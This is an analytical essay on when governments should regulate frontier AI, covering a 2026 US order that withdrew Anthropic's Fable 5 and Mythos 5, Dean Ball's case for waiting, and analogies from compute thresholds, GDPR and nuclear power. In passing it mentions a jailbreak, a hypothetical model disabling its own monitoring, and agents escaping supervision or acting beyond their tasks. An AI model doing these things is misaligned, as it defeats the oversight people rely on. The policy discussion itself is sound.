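The strongest government action of the year followed a developer's warning about its own model, not a loss of life. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It ordered agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and work with industry to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access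 to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government forced two models off the market.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits access to it |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order for voluntary reviews |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, to the public |
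| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that officials have approved a wide release of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the review framework but do not publish it |

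Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut everyone out. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence for outsiders to judge.

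When officials wanted to restrict a model, they had to stretch an export-control power designed for something else. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit and notes that a Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights. Trump's Commerce Department had repealed that rule in May 2025, thirteen months before officials sought to restrict the model.

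Critics who favoured oversight objected to the method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government approval, but called the order an arbitrary version of licensing, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models, and Lawfare reported that the administration had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or acting out of resentment towards the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, doubted that the order would help whatever the motive, because he saw the problem as the general rise in AI capabilities, not one model.

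### Dean Ball and the charge of de facto licensing

In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, compares the episode to a world with no drug regulator. A company announces a cancer cure that is lethal at a slightly higher dose. Officials offer a voluntary safety review, and the company skips it. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from rules that were "implausibly laissez-faire" for the risk to ones that almost every expert finds incomprehensibly strict.

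The parable is a little unfair to Anthropic. The order of 2 June gave officials until August to design the voluntary framework, so there was no finished programme to skip in the week Fable came out. Anthropic also says it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the American and British governments. However, Transformer reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to delay the release.

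Ball's broader point is sound, and it weakens the case for waiting. He told 80,000 Hours that he is sceptical of most AI regulation because he fears locking in a bad outcome. But he describes a government that rejected rules in advance and then panicked. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he also explained that every week of the delays was costly, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

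Removing the controls did not restore the old system. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Conner, who wrote that piece, also wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October. He found it unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer may also share its models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy sued for information in September. In early November officials were still refusing to release any,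 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Secrecy undermines the most promising part of the order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the planned test as a basis for a workable mandatory system, because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. In Yudkowsky's terms, the test would be an attempt to install a fire alarm. But if the threshold is classified, only a few officials will know when a model crosses it, and everyone else will still be looking to one another for cues about whether to worry. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that disabled its own monitoring but was mediocre at hacking.

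### Trump's changing position

Trump called AI risks a hoax in September, then on 4 October announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

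These remarks may show a president slowly taking the danger more seriously, or one saying different things to different audiences. Before he called the risks a hoax, he had approved a review system and his administration had withdrawn two models. His words are a poor guide to what the government will do after the next incident, so it is hard for others to count on a sensible response.

### Quick action and improvised rules

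Events in 2026 show that warnings can at least get a government's attention. An administration hostile to regulation ordered a review system within two months of a company's announcement and withdrew a model three days after its release. This counts against the strongest form of the Lemoine effect and supports the view that governments can act before anyone dies.

Officials responded to the same warnings with improvised rules. They had no law that let them block a dangerous model and no public standard for deciding which models were dangerous, so they used the most readily available power, against a company they were already fighting. One advantage of improvising was that the government reversed the ban in 19 days, whereas a statute with a badly chosen threshold could have lasted for years. A law passed in 2024 might also have missed the problem. But Anthropic, the company with the most to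 lose, said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Under such a process, officials would at least have had to give their reasons.

Officials also responded more strongly to the danger they already understood, which shows that they can recognise a warning about one danger while remaining unprepared for another. Hacking by foreigners led to emergency controls. Agents that escaped their makers' supervision, which are closer to what Yudkowsky and Hubinger fear, led to proposed bills and new company policies, but there was still no mandatory national framework in September.

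Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the warnings so far are enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By writing "another", he gives up the claim that no warning will come. His case depends on the next one being too late or too easily misread, and the events of 2026 seem to be stronger evidence that it would be misread than that it would be too late. Those events support preparing a response more than they support any particular ban.

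Yudkowsky wrote that if aliens were due in thirty years, anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should have a schedule showing what to start and when. A government that waits for a clearer warning about AI could publish the same kind of schedule, listing the event that would end the wait, the measures that would follow and how long each would take.

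## The objection that early rules aim at the wrong target

A schedule like that works only if it contains the right measures, and Dean Ball doubts that anyone can name them yet. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in December 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at over 80%, and maybe 90%. He also called the misuse of AI to cause a catastrophe an obvious threat. Most people who believe those things want strong rules soon, but Ball thinks governments "can do small things now" and should not attempt anything ambitious, because nobody understands the technology well enough. "Regulation invites path dependency", he said, meaning that an early rule shapes later choices and becomes hard to undo.

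### Ball's argument for waiting

His best example of an unknown is how AI will learn on the job. When he spoke, models could not easily pick up a new skill after training, the way a person can. Developers might fix this with an enormous context window (the amount of material a model can consider at once), or by finding a way for the model to keep changing its own weights as it works. A law built around testing before release would suit the first approach, because a regulator could expect people to use the same model it had tested. The law would do little if the weights kept changing, because a model that passed the test in March might be rather different by May.

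Ball also said that policymakers had missed the danger chatbots pose to children. This had become a major issue by 2025, after a 16-year-old boy who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length killed himself. Ball said that none of the main AI policy documents had mentioned children's safety, including the White House plan he had helped to write. That is too strong, because the EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age. But few people drafting AI laws in 2023 were thinking about teenagers confiding in chatbots. Ball blames people for bad predictions only when they write them into law.

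Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, sorts these worries into four kinds of mistake in his summary. One is that lawmakers could address the wrong problem. Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity by itself, and worries more that AI will give a few companies or officials too much power. Strict licensing meant to stop a model from turning against humanity could make that concentration of power worse, by leaving fewer people in control of the strongest models.

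Lawmakers could also choose the wrong tool, such as a compute threshold, which applies legal rules based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Ball would rather regulate the companies than use such a threshold.

Early rules could set up the wrong institution. In the interview, Ball mostly feared that professions protecting their jobs would capture it, though Wiblin's summary mentions capture by AI interests. Nevada and Illinois had already passed laws against therapy by chatbot. Ball expected teachers' unions and others to press any new AI regulator for similar protection, so that an office meant to prevent pandemics would end up spending its time on employment disputes.

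Finally, an early rule could block a solution that people will need later. Models with published weights might stop a handful of companies from controlling AI, and a law written with those companies in mind could make such models impossible to release. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong about this too, saying, "Maybe open source is actually terrible."

He makes exceptions where both the threat and the remedy are specific. Quantum computers could break widely used encryption, so it made sense for governments to set standards for new encryption before anyone had built a powerful enough machine. For similar reasons, he favours early work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, including checks on people who order synthetic DNA. He also supports transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, because they would help in almost any future.

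Ball's test for other rules is harder to defend. He will bet his own money on a forecast he is 60% or 70% sure of, but wants considerably more confidence before imposing a policy on millions of people. Wiblin objected that patients don't want a doctor who recommends one treatment and would privately choose another. Ball answered that he distrusts his intuitions, and that holding back gives better results on average because he could be mistaken. But he sets a high standard of proof for acting and none for waiting, as if waiting did no harm. Holding back gives better results only if a mistaken rule usually does more damage than a missing one, which is the point in dispute.

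Ball also never said how much evidence would be enough. In practice, using a single product changed his view considerably. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and when Ball used it he saw that the risks might arrive sooner than he had thought. He had opposed a California bill on frontier models that year, but in 2025 he supported its narrower successor, SB 53.

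Ball joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures on 6 July 2026, according to his announcement in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He had published his views for years before that, so the job does not explain them, but he now works for a company that the rules would bind. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) still ranks concentrated power as the most serious long-run risk. But he adds that the Hugging Face incident showed AI agents acting beyond their assigned tasks, and that people are right to worry about superintelligence "untethered" from human control. A year earlier he had said he "kind of" didn't buy the threat of models going rogue. The change is evidence for his claim that opinions about the right target move quickly. It also means that a law passed in 2024 against loss of control would have been better targeted than he believed then.

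### The Audio Home Recording Act

The favourite historical example on Ball's side of the debate is an American law about tape recorders. Ordinary cassettes lost quality each time a copy was copied, so record companies mostly put up with home taping. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which could be copied repeatedly with no loss of quality. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

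Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) explains the bargain. Manufacturers and importers of digital music recorders had to pay 2% of each machine's price, but at least $1 and at most $8, into a fund for musicians, publishers and record labels. They also had to build in a lock that let people copy an original recording but not a copy of it. In return, consumers could tape music for themselves without risking a lawsuit.

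Digital tape never caught on with the public, who copied music on computers instead. The law covered only machines designed or marketed mainly for copying music, and it excluded recordings stored on any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. When Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music from a computer, the record companies sued. A trial judge thought that exempting computers would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because any device could avoid it by passing the music through a computer first. The appeal court exempted them anyway. O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, replied that the judge might be right, but that Congress seemed to have designed the loophole. The fund held over $5 million in 2000 and had paid out all its money by 2015.

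*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article about rules that rely on poor proxies for their purpose, blames overconfidence. Congress wrote a complicated law around one machine that hardly anyone had bought. Authors Alliance is harsher, saying any technologist in 1992 could have told Congress that music would not stay on music equipment.

Yet O'Scannlain quotes a 1992 Senate report saying that a typical personal computer would not count as a recording device, so Congress had considered computers and deliberately left them out. *Everything You Want* (Bambauer, 2024) treats the Act as a case of capture, in which special interests got a law written to their specifications. If that is right, waiting until 1999 would have helped only somewhat. By then nobody could have overlooked how much music people kept on computers, but the same industries would still have been lobbying. The Act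 is good evidence against building a law around one device, but weaker evidence against legislating early.

### SB 1047 and the price of DeepSeek's model

Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The final version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

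Ball called his first article on the bill "California's effort to strangle AI". Amendments partly won him over, but he still thought the liability rules were premature and disliked the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

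Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek's technical report put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, but many people took it for the whole cost of creating the model. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to build R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, and later put the cost of that training at about $294,000.

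These omissions make the figure a bad guide to what a competitor would have to spend. They hardly matter for SB 1047, because the bill counted costs in nearly the same way, by the market price of the computing used in training. V3 would have fallen below the cost test by a factor of about 18. It would have missed the other test by even more. A standard approximation for the computation used to train a language model is

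$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each chunk of text and *D* is the number of chunks in its training data. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion chunks, so *C* was about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

This does not prove that the bill would have let a dangerous model through. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which by most estimates was also trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Wiener meant the bill for the generation after those models. The more significant problem is that the bill fixed its $100 million threshold in statute, though it let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027. The dollar threshold would have risen with inflation while the price of training a model of any given ability was falling fast.

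### Why compute thresholds age

Legislators use computation as a stand-in for danger because a developer can count it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure danger so early. The trouble is that the link between the two keeps changing. Chips improve, so that the computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Training methods improve as well. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a level of ability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* months it takes

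$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

After two years, training an equivalent model takes an eighth of the original computation. Each operation also costs half as much by then, so the total cost falls to a sixteenth, from $100 million to about $6 million, for example. The rates are uncertain, but the cost is certainly falling. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an older example, in which the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

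A fixed threshold therefore starts to miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. As developers train larger models, it also covers more and more that are ordinary for their time. A count of training operations leaves out the computation that reasoning models do while answering, which gives them much of their ability. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision.

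The United States had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which officials feared other countries would use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations the machine could perform each second.

| Year | Export threshold, in millions of operations a second |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
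| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

Officials responded quickly, raising the limit more than 400-fold in nine years, but the policy still failed. By the late 1990s anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. Even so, the government kept the measure until 2006.

Controls on AI chips have had a similar problem. When the Commerce Department restricted exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its best chips to comply with the rules and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The department banned both chips a year later, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

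Even so, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that a rule for frontier models almost certainly needs some sort of compute threshold. It recommends frequent reviews, a quick way to change the number, and a clause stating the rule's purpose so that courts can interpret it sensibly. An outdated number does fairly little harm if it only decides which models deserve a closer look, but it does more if it decides which models are legal. SB 53 kept the figure of 10²⁶, which Ball regrets.

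### Early rules that lasted

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. These banned a few experiments and set laboratory precautions for the rest according to their presumed risk. As researchers gained experience, most of the work looked much safer than they had feared. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, though the guidelines remain in use.

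On Ball's account, this should have gone badly, because scientists imagined a danger, largely misjudged it, and persuaded the government to act on their guess. But the mistake did not become permanent, partly because the guidelines were a condition of federal research grants and the NIH could rewrite them without Congress. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, and a statute might have been much harder to relax. Even so, some research stopped for a time, and James Watson, who had signed the original appeal, came to regard it as a mistake. Governments would also struggle to regulate AI through grant conditions, because the companies that build frontier models don't depend on public grants.

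The Montreal Protocol of 1987 erred in the opposite direction. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to halve their use by about the end of the century, which soon proved far too little. But they had also agreed to review the science at least every four years, and to let a large majority of members tighten the limits on any listed chemical without every country ratifying the change. In 1990 they moved to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

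Even this treaty had an unwelcome side effect. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The quick procedure applied only to chemicals already on the list, so governments needed a slower treaty amendment to cover HFCs and did not agree on one until 2016.

Whether the Montreal Protocol counts as early depends on the starting point. Governments acted before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, but by then companies had been selling CFCs for more than fifty years. The European Environment Agency counts CFCs among the harms that governments tackled too late.

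### Late rules and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection *Late lessons from early warnings* describes many such delays, including cases where officials ignored what it calls "loud and late" warnings. In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, published by edie, puts deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands. The collection also covers fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland that collapsed after years of overfishing.

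A book about late responses cannot show how often early ones would have been wasted. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For a 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, using national reviews where there were no international ones and research papers where there were neither.

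To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have restricted something because they suspected a risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
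- the response to a blight of American maize around 1970

About a third of the 88, including acid rain, turned out to be real risks. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the remaining two dozen or so were scares that regulators had never acted on, or cases where a measure had reduced one risk and increased another. The four genuine errors mainly cost money, although the swine flu campaign also caused some deaths.

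The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacked the study in an article on Cambridge Network's website. It called the confidence test subjective and complained that Hansen and Tickner had treated the safety of genetically modified crops as an open question. The complaint has some force, because a high bar for declaring something harmless will always leave many cases undecided, and a company loses money while its product is restricted, whether or not the product proves harmful.

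Four out of 88 also doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms, because most of the cases came from a few books and lists by critics of regulation. The study mainly tested whether the critics' examples were good, and most were not.

The study has a bigger limitation as a reply to Ball's objection. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the danger was real, whereas Ball accepts that AI is dangerous and asks whether an early rule would fit the danger. The Audio Home Recording Act would not count as a false alarm under their definition, because people did copy music on an enormous scale, but the Act was useless against them. The study is a good answer to anyone who says that AI risk is probably another baseless scare, but it is very little help in judging compute thresholds.

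### Whether mistakes can be corrected

The obvious reply to Ball is that legislatures can amend a bad law, and sometimes they do so quickly. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, with a definition so loose that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. After commentators pointed this out, the legislature repealed the law and passed a better one. But Congress never fixed the Audio Home Recording Act, which is still law. American agencies can change their own regulations more easily than Congress can change a statute, but they must normally publish a draft, invite comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. Many agencies also treat periodic reviews as a formality, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

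Nevada's mistake threatened every carmaker and buyer in the state, so many people wanted it fixed. By the time the recording law failed, computer makers had good reason not to push for a change. This suggests that errors tend to last longer when a rule is too narrow, because those it misses benefit from the gap, whereas people caught by an overly broad rule will campaign to change it.

A second reply is that having no rule also creates path dependency. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, points out that American courts are already regulating AI through private lawsuits, by deciding who can sue over which injuries. Ball welcomes this, because judges work from harms that have happened and can adapt as new cases arrive. But early precedents depend on who happens to sue first, and companies will build their businesses around them as they would around a statute.

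Sceptics of regulation often cite the early internet as a success for restraint. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think the American government's hands-off approach to it has held up better than the recording law. But that approach included an early statute, Section 230, passed in 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Ball told Wiblin that social media companies refused for years to deal with harm to children, and that AI companies have responded faster because they have no such protection. By his own account, an early decision to leave an industry alone shaped its behaviour for decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the belief that fast technology needs fast lawmaking "often wrong", but it would need to include this effect among the drawbacks of restraint.

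Wiblin also suggested that governments should pass rules early in order to learn from them, as software companies release a product and then improve it. California offers some support for this. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models, and the legislature drew on their work for SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. Ball thinks the second law is much better and says little was lost in the meantime, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. Lawmakers learned from a bill that never took effect, which fits Ball's argument, but they could not have done so if Wiener had followed Ball's advice and waited for the technology to take shape before writing it.

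Winter and Bullock also doubt governments' ability to predict technology, but they argue that an unprepared government will eventually regulate in a hurry and do it badly. They therefore want officials to spend the intervening years gaining expertise and information. This advice fits the events of June 2026 better than simply waiting does.

### What made early rules fail or last

| Early rule | What it was tied to | Who could change it | Result |
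|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | One kind of machine | Congress | Obsolete within seven years |
| Supercomputer export limits, 1990s | The speed of a single machine | Officials, quickly | Ineffective once people could link computers together |
| Nevada's driverless-car law, 2011 | A loose definition of the technology | State legislature | Repealed and replaced |
| DNA research guidelines, 1976 | Ranked levels of danger | The NIH, with scientific advice | Relaxed as the evidence improved |
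| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A list of harmful chemicals | A large majority of members, after regular reviews | Tightened repeatedly |

Revising a rule quickly helped, but it was not enough. American officials could change the supercomputer limit three times in one year and still failed, because the limit no longer had much to do with the danger. The two rules that lasted were tied more closely to the harm. A molecule of CFC destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, whereas an operation of computing power now produces far more capability than it did a few years ago. Both of the lasting rules also came with experts whose job was to say when the facts had changed, and the NIH showed that officials can loosen a rule as well as tighten it.

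These cases are few, and people remember them because they went strikingly well or badly, so we can't tell from them how often early rules fail. They do suggest that a duty to report serious accidents would stay useful longer than a ban on models above a certain size, since the duty would apply whatever technology caused the accident.

A clause allowing for revision won't provide the evidence needed to revise a rule. Biologists wanted looser rules and had the experimental results to justify them. The ozone treaty became stricter because scientists outside the chemical industry could measure the damage themselves. With AI, much of the evidence that a rule has become too weak will be inside the companies it restrains, and they have little reason to volunteer it.

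## The objection that early rules slow innovation and help rivals

Even a rule aimed at the right danger can do more harm than good if it delays something people need. Suppose a safety review delays for a year an AI system that would have helped researchers find a cancer drug. Some patients who could have lived would die, but their families would not know to blame the review. People hurt by a dangerous product can complain and sue, so officials have more reason to fear approving too much than too little.

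Large companies also cope with rules more easily than small ones, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A rule meant to restrain the biggest AI developers could therefore protect them from competition. If only one country restrains its developers, foreign rivals may take the lead. That country would then face the same dangers with less influence over the companies creating them.

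### Permissionless innovation and Draghi's warning

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned these worries into a general principle called "permissionless innovation", the title of his 2014 book. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless opponents can show that serious harm is likely. Winter and Bullock explain that, for AI, this would limit governments to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) gives some theoretical support for relying on liability, with a model in which it often works better than advance restrictions.

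The principle suits technologies whose harms are small enough to correct afterwards. Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's distrust of regulators, but argue that people who apply the principle to AI usually doubt that AI will become very powerful, whether or not they say so. Someone can think governments overregulated nuclear power stations without wanting private citizens to be able to buy nuclear bombs.

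In Europe, the best-known version of the objection comes from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, who reviewed the EU's competitiveness in 2024. He urged the EU to concentrate on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". According to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), he blamed the gap with America partly on the regulatory burden on young technology companies and partly on a shortage of venture capital.

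The EU has a severe shortage of venture capital. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. Repealing the AI Act would not create the missing funds. Europe's weakness in AI is therefore poor evidence of what regulation does, and researchers need cases where they can separate the effects of a law from those of other factors.

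### The EU's data-protection law

Economists have closely studied one such case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law covers firms anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

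Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. In their account, a developer launches an app only if

$$r - \Delta > C$$

where *r* is the revenue the developer would expect without the law, Δ is the revenue lost because the law limits the use of personal data, and *C* is the cost of development, which the law raises. If developers could predict revenue perfectly, the law would eliminate only the least valuable apps. But *r* is a guess, and some apps with poor prospects become hits. The number of new apps that quickly reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated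 that in the long run users would lose 32% of their consumer surplus, which is the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that the GDPR caused the drop in apps on Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, the first removal on that scale in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, even though its developers had to follow the same law.

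This makes the headline figures unreliable, but it doesn't show that the law was harmless. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019 and got answers that Google's clear-out cannot explain. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Research on investment has a better basis for comparison. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, as described in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences:

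$$\text{effect} = (\text{EU}_{\text{after}} - \text{EU}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the American change removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide boom. The last two rows of the table come from the follow-up by Jia and colleagues, who separated the deals by where the lead investor was based.

| Monthly deals | Change relative to the United States |
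|---|---|
| All EU ventures | −26.1% |
| EU ventures that depend more on data | about −31% |
| Early-stage EU deals | −34% |
| EU deals led by American investors | −20.6% |
| EU deals led by EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant |

The difference between American and European investors suggests that uncertainty caused some of the loss. In 2018 nobody knew quite what would count as compliance, and it was harder for an investor in California to find out than for one in Berlin. The figures may also overstate the total loss, because an American fund that moved its money from Paris to Boston reduced the European count without reducing the number of deals worldwide. Some businesses gained, as investment in European privacy and security start-ups rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*.

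Johnson's 2023 review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies of the GDPR report harm to firms, especially small ones. The evidence on innovation was more mixed. Johnson warns that American firms are an imperfect comparison because many of them also had to comply, and that any separate shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 would distort the results. Some studies also found that companies collected less personal data, which was the purpose of the law.

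Only part of this applies to rules for a handful of frontier developers. The GDPR raised costs for millions of products, including apps written by one person at home, but small start-ups would not have to comply with a law that covers only the largest AI companies. Such a law could still harm them indirectly, because many build products on frontier models, and nobody can predict which of those products will succeed. A rule that kept models off the market, or made it impossible to publish their weights, would raise *C* for all of these start-ups.

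### Nuclear power

People who fear overregulation often cite nuclear power because they can count the harm in lives lost. Coal and gas plants pollute the air far more than nuclear plants do, so when a country burns fossil fuel instead of building a reactor, its people breathe dirtier air.

Makarin, Qian and Wang tried to measure this in a preliminary 2024 paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. The number of nuclear plants grew quickly until the Chernobyl accident in 1986, after which construction in democracies almost stopped. By extending the earlier trend, they calculated that the world has 389 fewer plants than it would otherwise have had. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they also calculated that each extra plant could have saved more than 800,000 years of life, for a total of 318 million since 1986.

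Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this number literally. They could not estimate how many people might have died in accidents at the extra plants, and the calculation assumes that the boom of the 1970s and early 1980s would have lasted for decades. But even a tenth of that number would be an enormous loss, and hardly any of the victims would know what had harmed them.

The next question is how much of the slowdown regulation caused. In the United States, regulators take six or seven years to approve a plant and have often changed the requirements during construction. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the construction cost per unit of new capacity rose by about 115%, although engineers expect each copy of a design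 to be cheaper than the last.

Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government database lists the spread of safety rules as a cause, but also poor planning and low morale among workers, who had to redo work as designs kept changing. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules likewise explain only part of that rise.

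Politics contributed too, as the nuclear industry's competitors made use of the public's fear after the accident. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the election cycle of the accident, though the estimate is only weakly significant. British MPs sponsored by mining unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power but did not speak more about other health and safety issues.

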